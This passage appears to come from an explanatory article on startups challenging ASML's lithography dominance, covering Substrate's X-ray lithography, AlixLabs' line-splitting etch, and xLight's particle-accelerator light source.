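Substrate, a startup in San Francisco, announced in October 2025 that it was developing X-ray lithography and hoped to begin making chips in 2028. It intends to run its own fabs, so its success would give chip designers an alternative to TSMC but would not give TSMC a replacement for ASML's machines. The Swedish company AlixLabs uses etching to split each printed line in two. This could reduce the number of exposures a chip needs, but the fab would still have to print the original lines. Bits&Chips reported in October 2026 that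 the Belgian research centre Imec would test the process on full wafers. There is little public evidence that any of these projects had printed leading-edge logic chips in volume by late 2026.

The American startup xLight, which wants to replace only the machine's light source, could weaken ASML's hold sooner. Its source would be based on a particle accelerator and use no tin droplets, so it would create none of the debris that dirties the collector. The company aims to have a working prototype by 2028, and in December 2025 the US Commerce Department announced plans to invest up to $150 million in it. A fab with such a source would no longer need ASML's droplet generators, but it would still depend on ASML for the optics, wafer stage and control software, and probably for help connecting the source to the machine.
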